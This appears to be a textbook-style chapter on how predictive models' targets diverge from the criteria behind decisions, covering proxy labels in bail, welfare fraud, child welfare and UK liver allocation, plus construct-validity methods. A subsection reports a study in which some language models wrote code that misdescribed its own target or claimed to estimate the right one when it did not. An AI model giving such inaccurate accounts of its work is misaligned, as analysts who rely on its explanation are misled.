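Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, place decision dependency in a wider causal framework. They draw a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing influences another. The facts in the data influence the decision, and so do facts that only the human decision-maker sees. The decision may then influence both the outcome people care about and the proxy recorded for it. Five problems can follow:

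- *Outcome measurement error*: the proxy differs systematically from the intended outcome.
- *Intervention effects*: the decision changes the outcome.
- *Selective labels*: the data contain an outcome only for people who received a particular decision.
- *Selection bias*: past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the data on each decision over-represent some groups and under-represent others.
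- *Confounding*: something missing from the data, like frailty in the example above, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Outcome measurement error can arise in any prediction task, but the other four matter only where the decision affects the outcome. They don't apply to a model that estimates the nutritional content of food, because no decision based on the estimate changes the food. In most of the systems in this field, the decision does affect the outcome, so a reviewer can save time by asking at the start whether the diagram needs an arrow from the decision to the outcome.

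The framework also helps identify which hypothetical outcome to estimate. A programme that offers extra help usually requires an estimate of people's risk without that help. A lender needs to know the risk if the person gets the loan, and a judge considering pretrial release needs to know the risk if the person is released. The informative past cases for a lending model are therefore the people who received loans.

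*Ground(less) Truth* divides the developer's work into a measurement step, which chooses recorded data to represent the intended outcome, and a prediction step, which trains a model to predict those data. Testing on held-out cases checks only the prediction step. For the measurement step, Guerdan and colleagues recommend several kinds of evidence. One is the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare in which a reviewer imagines that the model predicts its label perfectly and asks what would still worry her. The table of eight nursing-home patients was a test of this kind.

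The problems can also interact. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed data on a care programme that used medical cost as a proxy for need. Among patients without high need, the proxy wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those outside the programme and 64% of those enrolled. Among patients with high need, it missed 39% of those outside the programme and 13% of those enrolled. A likely reason is that enrolled patients receive closer medical supervision, which raises their medical costs.

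If two patients each have a 50% chance of high need, then at those error rates the chance that the proxy indicates high need is about 49% for the one outside the programme (half of 61% plus half of 37%) and about 76% for the one enrolled. Help made people look safer in the example with groups A and B, but here it makes them look sicker, so a reviewer can't assume the direction of the distortion.

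Correcting one problem may leave the other in place. The researchers showed this with simulated data, where they knew every true outcome and could vary how often the proxy was wrong. The accuracy figures cover five patterns of proxy error:

| What the model corrected for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither problem | 47–56% |
| Proxy error only | 60–62% |
| Past decisions only | 51–75% |
| Both, with the proxy's error rates known | 73–75% |
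| Both, with the error rates estimated from the data | 65–69% |

A model that corrected only for past decisions reached 75% when the proxy erred equally often in both directions, but 51% when the proxy's only errors were missed true cases. The simpler correction may therefore be enough, but someone has to know how the proxy errs to tell whether it is.

That knowledge has to come partly from outside the data. Researchers may have a separate estimate of how many heart attacks go undiagnosed, or a reliable test that rules a condition out for some patients. A wrong assumption can spoil the correction. In data from an Oregon health insurance lottery, the method did badly when it assumed that some people were certain to develop a chronic condition, whereas the highest probability a model estimated for anyone was about 85%. The corrected model also needs ignorability, which the researchers consider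 probably the most demanding of its assumptions.

They also warn that adjusting error rates can distract from a more basic difference between the proxy and the goal. A child-welfare model may forecast long-term outcomes while social workers are trying to judge whether a child is safe now, and no error rate describes that difference well.

### Language models that write the prediction code

Analysts now ask large language models to write much of this code, which can leave the choice of prediction target to the language model. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly instructed AI agents to favour a particular outcome measure, and 92% of the expert analysts working with them chose that measure.

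Zhang and Coston tested whether language models deal with decision dependency when they write such code. They used 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. Each model received a task description, a data dictionary and ten sample rows, and had to write a program and explain it. The tasks were to predict new reports to a child-welfare hotline, the cost of a patient's health care, and the earnings of people who might join a job-training programme. In each task, the intended target was the outcome without intervention.

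The researchers wrote seven versions of each prompt. One gave no guidance. Three explained in ordinary language how the decision could affect the outcome, stating the target more and more explicitly. Another stated the target in formal notation and told the model to assume ignorability. Another told it to train only on untreated cases. The last combined the formal target, the assumption and the training instruction. With 30 answers to each version and two sets of child-welfare data, the study produced 9,240 responses.

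The table shows the share of programs that used a suitable method to estimate the outcome without intervention. "Brief context" is the least explicit of the three ordinary-language prompts.

| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Brief context | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
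| Brief context | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full specification | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full specification | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few sentences about the setting were enough to get the newer models to write the right program. Without those sentences, they usually failed in child welfare and almost always in health care. The better results for employment may not reflect better reasoning. That dataset is famous in research on cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models' training data included discussions of it.

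Many answers described the problem but left it in the code. Without guidance, this happened in 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, 40% of their health-care answers and 14% of their employment answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned decision dependency in 28 of its 30 child-welfare answers and dealt with it in none. Most of the newer models' 167 answers that described the problem without fixing it did warn that the program did not estimate outcomes without intervention. The warning appeared in all 21 employment answers, 63 of the 86 child-welfare answers and 25 of the 60 health-care answers. An analyst who ran the code would get the wrong target unless they read the warning and fixed the program.

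Some explanations are worse because they misdescribe the code or say that the program estimates the right target when it estimates something else. With the three ordinary-language prompts, 8.1% of the older models' answers were misleading in one of these ways, compared with 2 of the newer models' 1,350 answers.

Even a suitable program depends on assumptions that its user may never see. When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, nearly all of them did, but only 2.4% of the older models' suitable answers and 21.1% of the newer models' named any assumption behind the method. The prompt with the full specification tells the model to assume ignorability, so a score of 100% means that the code follows from that assumption. Someone still has to check whether the assumption is true.

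The figures have other limitations. Zhang and Coston did not run the programs, and they used another language model to score the answers. Its judgments of the code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 answers in the main check on newer models, though agreement was lower for some judgments of the explanations. The child-welfare and health-care records were synthetic, and the study did not measure what analysts would do with the answers.

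A reviewer should fill in the target record from the code rather than from the explanation that comes with it. She needs to see which columns the program uses for the outcome, the decision and the known facts, which rows it trains on, how it weights those rows, and how it produces a prediction for a new person.

Zhang and Coston did not test whether language models detect a poor proxy. In the health-care task, a program that counted as correct still predicted cost, which the researchers call an imperfect proxy for health need.

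## Deciding what kind of gap there is and whether a better label could close it

A reviewer who compares the governing criterion with the target record can usually see that they differ. She then has to work out what kind of gap it is, because a better label can narrow only some gaps.

Coston and colleagues count poor proxies, tasks with several goals, and decision dependency as "target misalignment". They deal separately with inputs that have no plausible connection to the target, and with training data from a different group of people than the model will score.

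The table subdivides target misalignment by what might fix it, and adds criteria that do not call for a forecast. It combines distinctions from several sources, none of which presents them in this form. It leaves out decision dependency, which can accompany any of these gaps. A "yes" to a test question points to the gap in that row.

| Gap | Real case | Test question | What might narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
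| Poor recording | Re-arrest, standing in for offending | Would the label be right if the people keeping the records caught every case and made no mistakes? | Better records, or a correction for known errors |
| A different quality | Any inaccuracy in a benefit claim, standing in for fraud | Could a flawless record of the label still count people who lack the quality in the criterion? | A different label |
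| Wrong time horizon | Five-year survival, standing in for years of life gained from a liver transplant | Would a longer or shorter window change who comes first? | A different window |
| Merged aims | Missed court dates, standing in for deliberate flight | Would the decision-maker want to treat two people differently although the label counts them the same? | Separate labels |
| Not a forecast | Predicted risk, standing in for proof that a parent committed fraud | Does the answer depend on what someone has already done, or on what she is entitled to now? | No outcome label; someone has to establish the facts |

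### Re-arrest and offending

Nobody has a record of every crime, so developers of pretrial risk tools use arrests instead. In their 2023 survey of predictive systems, Wang and colleagues listed the target of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use, as re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court.

Arrest records miss offences that police never learn of, and they sometimes include people who committed no offence. These errors also fall unevenly across racial groups. Coston and colleagues cite a large body of research showing racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that people of different races commit at similar rates.

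Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods will commit another offence. Police arrest 60% of those offenders in the first neighbourhood and 30% in the second, so the re-arrest rates are 12% and 6%. A model that predicts re-arrest accurately will rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. This is *label bias*, an error in a proxy label that differs systematically between groups or kinds of case.

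More arrest records would only reproduce the 12% and the 6%, but information about detection would help. If a good survey showed that police catch 60% of offenders in one neighbourhood and 30% in the other, dividing the recorded rates by those figures would give 20% for both. Dividing by a single average detection rate of 45% would give about 27% and 13%, and one neighbourhood would still look twice as dangerous as the other.

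Some developers have counted only re-arrests that ended in a conviction. This excludes some wrongful arrests but still misses offences the police never discovered, and it makes the label depend on whatever influenced the decision to prosecute. Whether it improves the label depends on which errors do more harm.

### Inaccurate claims and repeat reports

Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish from a benefit claim. According to Coston, the UK Department for Work and Pensions trained a fraud-detection algorithm on whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, a label that covers honest mistakes as well as deception. Independent investigations later found that the algorithm's error rates differed systematically by disability, age and other characteristics.

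Better record-keeping would not solve this problem. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 claimants whose earnings change every week, 200 submit inaccurate claims, and 10 of those 200 are committing fraud. In another group of 1,000 with steady earnings, 60 submit inaccurate claims, and 30 of those 60 are committing fraud. Investigators guided by a model that correctly predicts inaccuracy will focus on the first group, because its inaccuracy rate is 20% compared with 6% in the second, even though fraud is three times as common in the second group.

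The same label might work well if the department wanted to find overpayments, because an honest mistake would cost it as much as fraud. The gap arises when someone treats the score as a measure of fraud.

A better label for fraud would be the finding of a completed investigation that examined intent. But such findings exist only for claims that were investigated, and if the old algorithm selected those claims, the new label would still reflect its selections. The department could avoid this by also investigating a random sample of claims, which would take staff time and put some blameless people through an investigation.

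Repeat reports to child-welfare hotlines pose a similar difficulty. A teacher is right to report a suspicious bruise even if the child turns out to have fallen off a bicycle, so even a perfect record of reports would include children whom nobody had harmed. Reports also miss some children who are being harmed. Coston and colleagues add that people are more likely to report families of colour and poor families than other families at the same level of real risk.

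Repeat reports therefore suffer from poor recording and also measure a different quality. The two gaps aren't sharply separated, and re-arrest is also a borderline case, since police may lawfully arrest someone who later proves to be innocent. A reviewer can leave the classification unsettled as long as she knows whether finding the missing cases would be enough or whether the developer should look for another column.

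One candidate label is the child's removal from home. Wang and colleagues describe the target of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County used at its hotline, as placement in foster care or multiple referrals within two years. Placement at least follows an investigation. But the agency that uses the score also decides on placement, so if it has been too quick to remove children from some families, the model will learn to predict removal for similar families.

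The argument for using placement as a proxy relies partly on hospital records. Coston and colleagues report Vaithianathan and colleagues' finding that the tool's risk score for home removal also identified children at higher risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay for an injury. This evidence is useful because the child-welfare agency doesn't decide who goes to hospital. However, it supports placement as a proxy for physical injury more than for neglect, which may never bring a child to an emergency department.

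Evidence of this kind did not settle the matter in Oregon. Wang and colleagues note that the state withdrew a similar tool after critics published findings of racial bias in Allegheny's.

### Five-year survival and liver transplants

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, changed how it offers livers donated after brain death. These make up about half of all donor livers, according to the patient charity British Liver Trust. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers had previously gone to transplant centres by region, and within each centre to patients by estimated need. The new scheme offers most of them to named patients anywhere in the country, in order of a *Transplant Benefit Score*. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering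 Scheme*, the expected results are more years of life gained from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as a difference between two estimates:

score = five-year survival after a transplant from this donor − five-year survival on the waiting list

One statistical model estimates survival on the waiting list and another estimates survival after a transplant. The score subtracts the first estimate from the second, so a patient close to death gets a high score only if a transplant would probably keep her alive. It is meant to measure capacity to benefit, not just present illness.

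The difficulty is the five-year window. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement, PSC Support (a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis) and six other patient organisations say that the scheme's designers lacked longer-term data when they set it up. They argue that the window underestimates the benefit to younger people. An invented pair of patients shows how that can happen:

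| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive in five years with a transplant | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of being alive in five years without one | 40% | 20% |
| Difference | 50 points | 60 points |
| Average further life if alive at five years, with a transplant | 30 years | 10 years |
| Average further life if alive at five years, without one | 5 years | 5 years |
| Years gained after the fifth year | 0.9 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 25 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 |

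Ranking by five-year survival gives the older patient the liver, but the younger patient gains far more when later years are counted. The last row leaves out the first five years, but including them can't reverse that result because nobody can gain more than five years in that period.

There is evidence that the scheme favours older patients. The charities quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the predicted benefit for older patients, even some too well to qualify for the list, exceeded that for many younger patients with severe disease. The window may not fully explain this. The charities also question how much weight the calculation gives to age, and a longer window would not change that weight unless someone re-estimated the models. The way to test the window's effect is to recalculate real patients' scores with a longer window and count how many places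 would go to different patients.

There has been no clear lasting fall in the early deaths that the scheme was meant to prevent. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, followed adults on the non-emergency list for a year after they joined. In the yearly groups since 2018, between 6% and 12% died or became too ill to stay on the list, compared with 10% to 11% before. The period includes the pandemic, and these figures cannot show what effect a different window would have had.

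NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score since 2018. It updated the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it set the effect of the patient being in hospital to zero. The charities were still asking for a change to the "five-year cap" in April 2025, so the window was still in place.

A review committee then recommended changes beyond the window. In *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to a draft of the committee's report, the charity PSC Support welcomed recommendations to base the score on need, including quality of life, and to stop using age as an unadjusted variable. Around the end of that year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that implementation would follow.

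Moving from benefit to need would change the criterion as well as the label. The British Liver Trust describes three goals that the NHS considered: saving the sickest first, getting the most life out of each liver, and giving each liver to the person who gains most from it. Each would pick a different person. A longer window is a better label only for someone who has already chosen years of life gained as the criterion. Even then, longer forecasts bring other problems. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant. It failed partly because patients whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant, which gave patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

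A reviewer should also check which version is in use. PSC Support complained that changes to the liver scheme that everyone had agreed on had still not been made after more than five years.

### Missed court dates and deliberate flight

Liu and colleagues describe pretrial risk tools as aiming to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court or commit a new crime. Court records show who missed a hearing, but the label is the same for a defendant who left the country and one who had the wrong date, couldn't get time off work or was in hospital.

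Suppose 100 defendants have unstable jobs and no car. Thirty miss a hearing: 28 because they forget or can't get there, and two because they flee. In a second group of 100, who have money and relatives abroad, 15 miss a hearing, 12 of them because they flee. A model that predicts missed hearings would rate the first group as twice the risk, but a judge worried about flight should be more concerned about the second. Text reminders and bus tickets might prevent most of the first group's missed hearings.

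The law does not always settle whether a developer should predict flight or failure to appear. The Bail Reform Act, which governs release in US federal courts, uses both. A serious risk that the defendant will flee is one ground for holding a detention hearing. The judge must then decide whether any conditions would reasonably assure that the defendant appears as required and that other people are safe. A forecast of missed court dates bears more directly on the question of appearance than on flight.

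Separate labels for flight and other absences would let a court respond differently to different defendants, but they are hard to build. Somebody would have to record why each defendant was absent, and a rough proxy, such as whether he came back within a few days, would misclassify some. Flight is also much rarer than absence, so a model has fewer cases to learn from. Lum and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, found that individual predictions of failure to appear are already uncertain enough to put defendants with the same true risk in very different risk groups.

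Leaving an aim out can do as much harm as merging it with another. Coston and colleagues describe hotline workers who want to reduce both immediate danger to a child and the long-term risk of neglect. If a developer trains and tests a model on only one of these aims, the test will overstate how well the model serves both together, which is called *omitted payoff bias*. Two separate scores would show the workers where the aims conflict. If the scores are combined into one number, whoever is responsible for the policy should decide how much weight to give neglect relative to danger.

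### Criteria that do not call for a forecast

In 2013 the Netherlands began using a predictive algorithm to detect welfare fraud. Wang and colleagues report that it led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, leaving some with debts of hundreds of thousands of euros. Many of the decisions used incorrect data, and parents had no effective way to challenge them. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

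Correct data would have spared some of those parents. But whether a parent had committed fraud depended on what she had done and what she had intended. A high score could be a reason to open her file, but it could not establish either of those things.

The same holds for an entitlement, such as Medicare coverage of skilled nursing, and for deserved punishment. To the extent that a sentence is supposed to match the seriousness of the crime, the later conduct of similar offenders is irrelevant. Where sentencing law also aims to protect the public, that aim does require a forecast, and the reviewer should list it on a separate line.

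In the other four gaps, the criterion depends at least partly on something that will happen, or that someone could later find out and record. A better label could include an unrecorded offence, intent that an investigation could have asked about, a patient's survival beyond the fifth year, or the fact that a defendant was in hospital. But when the criterion concerns past conduct, present entitlement or what someone deserves, an outcome label is evidence about something other than the criterion, however accurate it becomes.

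The kind of gap depends on the decision as well as the criterion, which is why fraud appears in both the British and the Dutch cases. An agency choosing which claims to investigate needs to estimate what it would find, and a label that separates fraud from honest error would improve that estimate. But the agency needs evidence about a particular person to decide that they are guilty.

A developer could use the findings of experts who examined past cases as the label, training a model to predict what a careful reviewer would conclude about a patient's need for skilled care. Wang and colleagues call this "automating judgment" and treat it separately from forecasting. Such a model targets the right quality and would be a sensible way to decide which files a reviewer should read first. However, it would reproduce the experts' mistakes, though not their inconsistency. And where the law requires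 a decision based on the patient's own history and clinical notes, an accurate prediction of a reviewer's conclusion does not replace the review.

To separate these cases, it can help to ask a question that Coston and colleagues suggest, which is what the decision-maker would want to know from an oracle who could answer anything about the future. For the child-welfare hotline, they propose asking whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The developer then compares that answer with the outcomes in the data and asks for which people the two are likely to differ. The exercise works well for gaps that a better label could narrow, but it assumes that the criterion is about the future. If the reviewer would rather ask the oracle about the past, for instance whether a claimant meant to deceive, a forecast is the wrong tool for that decision.

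### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues reach a more general conclusion. They use *predictive optimization* for systems that apply machine learning to predict a future outcome for individuals and then make decisions about those individuals from the predictions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system that exercises power over people must at least achieve the goals that its owners use to justify it. For these systems the goals are accuracy, fairness and efficiency.
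2. Seven shortcomings undermine those goals. Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. The target differs from what people care about. The training data differ from the place of use. Social outcomes are hard to predict. Performance differs between groups in ways that no algorithm can repair. Proper appeals use up the savings. People change their behaviour to suit the score.
3. The shortcomings come from steps that all such systems share, so new systems will probably have them too.
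4. Technical fixes cannot remove them without giving up what made the approach attractive, such as the cheap reuse of existing data.
5. Therefore people should presume that a new system of this kind is illegitimate until its developers and users have answered each objection.

For the third premise, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. They looked for each of the seven shortcomings in each system and found at least partial evidence in all 56 combinations. This result is limited because they had picked the eight for their serious decisions and widespread use, and because all seven entries for Velogica, a life-insurance tool, rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. They attributed the many partial entries to secretive developers and a shortage of research, which is a good reason to demand disclosure but doesn't show how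 large the flaws are.

A defender can reply that some laws, such as bail statutes, call for a forecast. That answers the objection that prediction is the wrong kind of evidence for the decision, but it doesn't close the other gaps or settle what to do with the forecast. A judge who knows that a defendant will probably miss his hearing still doesn't know whether a reminder would get him there. Kleinberg and colleagues had argued that in many policy problems a good forecast is enough, because the decision doesn't affect the outcome being predicted, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues looked for such problems and found none.

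A statute also does not make a tool's forecasts suitable for a particular court. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

Another reply is that a proxy can be good enough. Nearly every system has some mismatch, as Wang and colleagues accept, so a mismatch alone is not enough reason to reject a system. The system should be compared with whatever the organisation would do otherwise, and judges' intuitions and fixed eligibility rules rely on proxies too. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but they warn that wider reforms make it difficult to attribute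 the fall to the tools. California's voters rejected a similar proposal, Proposition 25, after advocacy groups raised concerns about inaccuracy and bias.

A fair comparison should include simpler methods. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS, with access to 137 inputs, was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and a model with two inputs nearly matched it. When places on a programme are scarce and nobody can predict well who would succeed, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They doubt this would suit bail, where people have a stronger claim to equal treatment.

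Both replies weaken the presumption that a system will fail, but they do less to weaken the demand that developers and users, rather than the public, produce the evidence. Wang and colleagues would ask less of a travel agency choosing whom to show an advertisement than of a court choosing whom to jail, and they allow that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse. A developer who says a proxy is good enough makes a claim about particular people and a particular decision, and has the data to test it. The task is harder when the model forecasts an outcome but the decision is about guilt or entitlement, because showing that the forecast is accurate would not answer the objection.

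## Building the argument that a score can stand for the criterion

To show that a proxy is good enough, a developer has to argue from what the model forecasts to what the decision requires. Psychologists have studied this kind of argument since the 1950s, because their tests are meant to measure constructs such as anxiety and intelligence. Most of their methods also work for predictive models, but the methods are poorly suited to a legal status such as "medically necessary".

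### Testing a measure against a theory

If everyone accepts a recorded outcome as the definition of what a test measures, criterion validity is enough. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the harder case, where no available outcome fully defines the quality being measured. The need for skilled care is one such quality.

Cronbach and Meehl's method starts with a theory of the construct, a set of statements connecting it to other things, at least some of them observable. They called this set a *nomological network*. The researcher uses it to predict how a good measure should behave, then tests those predictions.

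Their example is a test, X, that might measure proneness to anxiety. Scores on X have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.) But X might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also dread failing. Other evidence supports the anxiety interpretation. X has a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with anxiety score higher than people without a diagnosis. X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

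Someone who claims that a discharge forecast measures the need for skilled nursing or therapy can make predictions in the same way:

- Patients who need intravenous feeding should score higher than patients who need only help with dressing.
- A patient's score should rise if her wound becomes badly infected.
- Her score should stay the same if she runs out of money for the daily charge, or if a place in a care home becomes free.

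A good forecast of departure will probably fail the last test, because money and care-home places affect when people leave.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a correlation can be too high. An intelligence-test question that correlated 0.95 with age among primary-school children would be suspect, because children of the same age differ in intelligence. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should doubt that a score measures need if it agrees almost perfectly with departure dates.

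They wanted researchers to estimate *how* valid a test is rather than declare it valid. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is then unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36%. The true figure is probably between 36% and 84%. This range is wide, but it is more informative than a vendor's statement that a tool "has been validated".

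The method works only as well as the theory behind it. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that psychologists would know exactly what anxiety is once they knew all the laws involving it. *ALIGNS* (2025), a paper on using a language model to build networks of such laws, observes that nobody has found those laws in the 70 years since.

People also have to agree on what the construct means. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Unlike psychologists, who may choose their own definitions, a Medicare Advantage plan has to use the definition of "need" in the regulations. An insurer that took "need" to mean "room for improvement" could sincerely validate a score that Medicare's rules would not support.

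### Agreement with the right measures and difference from the wrong ones

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a measure has to pass two kinds of test. It should agree with other good measures of the same construct (*convergent validity*), and there should be evidence that it does not mainly capture a different construct (*discriminant validity*).

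Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence of validity when their methods differ. Two models trained on the same billing records may agree because both have learned the faults in those records. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two constructs by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

In this invented example, a company claims that its score measures the need for skilled care. A reviewer suspects that it mainly reflects obstacles to going home, such as stairs or the lack of an aide. The company also calculates a score for those obstacles from the same records it uses for the first score. The reviewer asks a nurse to examine the same patients and rate both their need and their obstacles.

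| | Need, from records | Obstacles, from records | Need, nurse's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, from records | 0.70 | | |
| Need, nurse's rating | **0.45** | 0.25 | |
| Obstacles, nurse's rating | 0.55 | **0.60** | 0.30 |

The figures in bold compare two measures of the same construct. The company's need score correlates at 0.45 with the nurse's rating of need, which looks encouraging on its own.

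But the need score correlates more strongly with the nurse's rating of *obstacles*, at 0.55, even though the two measures share neither a construct nor a method. Its correlation with the company's own obstacles score is higher still, at 0.70. The nurse's two ratings correlate at only 0.30, so need and obstacles are probably not that closely related in the patients themselves. Much of the 0.70 probably comes from the records that both company scores use. The reviewer should conclude that the company has not shown that its score measures need.

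Campbell and Fiske also required that the constructs be related in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this takes at least three constructs, because two have only one relationship between them.

They found that published tests often failed these comparisons. For example, R. L. Thorndike's data, published in 1936, included three tests of "social intelligence": memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognising mental states. The average correlation among the three was 0.28, but their average correlation with tests of general mental alertness was 0.33, even when the tasks were of a different type. The data therefore did not support treating social intelligence as a separate ability.

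The matrix requires several measures of each construct, but a developer may have only one measure of the construct she wants to rule out. Coston designed her statistical test of discriminant validity for that situation.

### Interpretation, use and consequences

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) extended validity to the use of a score, defining it as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of the score and the actions people base on it. A test has no validity apart from a particular interpretation and use. A reviewer who is told that a tool is "valid" should therefore ask for which interpretation, which people and which decision.

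Messick named two main threats to validity. *Construct underrepresentation* means a measure leaves out part of the construct. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means something outside the construct affects the scores, as when a history test penalises slow readers. Length of stay has both problems as a measure of the need for skilled care. It cannot show whether the patient needed such care on each day she stayed, and it varies with insurance and housing.

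For Messick, harm counts against the validity of a use only when it comes from a flaw in the score. Suppose two patients lose coverage. One no longer needs skilled care but can't afford an aide at home. The other still needs skilled care but has a short forecast because insurers ended payment early for similar patients. Messick would treat the first case as a problem of social policy and only the second as evidence against the score.

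Jacobs and Wallach adapted this tradition for computational systems and distinguished seven kinds of evidence. The questions below apply these kinds to a length-of-stay score that an insurer uses as evidence of need.

| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to clinicians who know the patients? |
| Content validity | Does the score cover every part of the need for skilled care, and nothing else? |
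| Convergent validity | Does it agree with careful clinical assessments of the same patients? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow something else more closely, such as ability to pay? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict other events that need should affect, such as complications when skilled care stops? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it reproduce what clinicians already know, for example that extensive bedsores require more skilled care than minor ones? |
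| Consequential validity | What happens to patients and facilities when insurers use it? |

These kinds of evidence are not equally strong. Coston and colleagues point out that failing on face validity is a reason to reject a measure, but passing is only weak evidence that the measure is valid. They also cite a warning that when a score is compared with another measure to test convergent validity, both may have the same limitations. According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), practitioners in the field are most familiar with checking whether a score predicts an outside variable. Most of the evidence in a validation report may therefore be of this kind.

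Coston places Jacobs and Wallach's paper in a growing line of work on mismatches between constructs and proxies that also includes Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) and Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025).

### The chain from recorded stays to a denial

A reviewer can't tell from a list of seven kinds of evidence which to collect first. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, worried that researchers with no guidance would collect whatever was easiest, and so make quick progress without knowing whether it was in the right direction.

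His solution was to write out every inference and assumption that leads from the score to the decision. He called this the *interpretive argument*. A second argument, the *validity argument*, consists of the evidence for the first and should concentrate on its most doubtful assumptions.

Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place students in calculus or remedial algebra. The stated assumptions are that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right skills, and that the pass mark is in the right place. The college also assumes, without saying so, that the remedial course teaches what the students lack, that students who pass the test would gain little from that course, and that the calculus course couldn't simply be redesigned to suit everyone. The placement system would fail if the remedial course were useless, even if the test measured algebra perfectly.

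When a plan denies coverage because of a length-of-stay forecast, the argument has four links:

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| From recorded stays to a forecast for this patient | She resembles the patients in the data, and the model has correct facts about her | Accuracy on recent patients in similar facilities, and a check of her own data |
| From the forecast to a claim about her need | Patients leave when their need for daily skilled care ends | Clinical reviews showing when need ended, and records of why patients left |
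| From that claim to a finding under the rule | She fails at least one condition for coverage now | Her medical history, clinical notes and physicians' recommendations, checked against each condition |
| From the finding to a denial | The rule ends coverage on that finding, and the plan handles doubtful cases acceptably | The text of the rule, and evidence of how often denials are wrong and what happens to those patients |

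A high accuracy figure supports only the first link, and only partly, because a model can be accurate on average while using a poor description of one patient. *Representation Fidelity* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) proposes comparing the data a system holds about a person with that person's self-description. Its example is a German form for care allowances, which rates people's independence in daily activities and deals badly with conditions that come and go. A patient with such a condition might likewise get a forecast that is too short if assessed on a good day.

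The second link needs evidence from outside the departure records. Coston draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's principle that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have exposed a flaw if there were one. Testing forecasts against departure dates could not expose a flaw in this link, as the table of eight nursing-home patients showed.

A developer can gain more by choosing a better label than by improving the model. Suppose a model predicts the correct departure day for 90% of patients, and 60% of patients leave on the day their need for daily skilled care ends. If the two are unrelated, both are true for 54% of patients. (This ignores predictions that miss the departure day but happen to match the day the need ended.) A perfect model would raise the figure to 60%. A label that matched the end of need for 80% of patients would raise it to 72% if the model predicted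 that label with the same 90% accuracy.

The third link is about the patient's own condition on the day of the decision. A forecast made at admission can't reflect an infection that began on day ten. Even with strong evidence that most patients like her no longer need skilled care, the regulations would still require the plan to consider her own history and notes.

The fourth link differs from Kane's college example, in which the college has to show that remedial algebra helps the students it sends there. A plan doesn't have to show that a denial benefits the patient, because lawmakers have already decided what follows if she doesn't meet the legal criterion. But when the evidence is uncertain, the plan still makes a value judgment about whether to risk ending care too early or paying for too long. If it stops paying whenever there is doubt, it should have to state and defend that practice.

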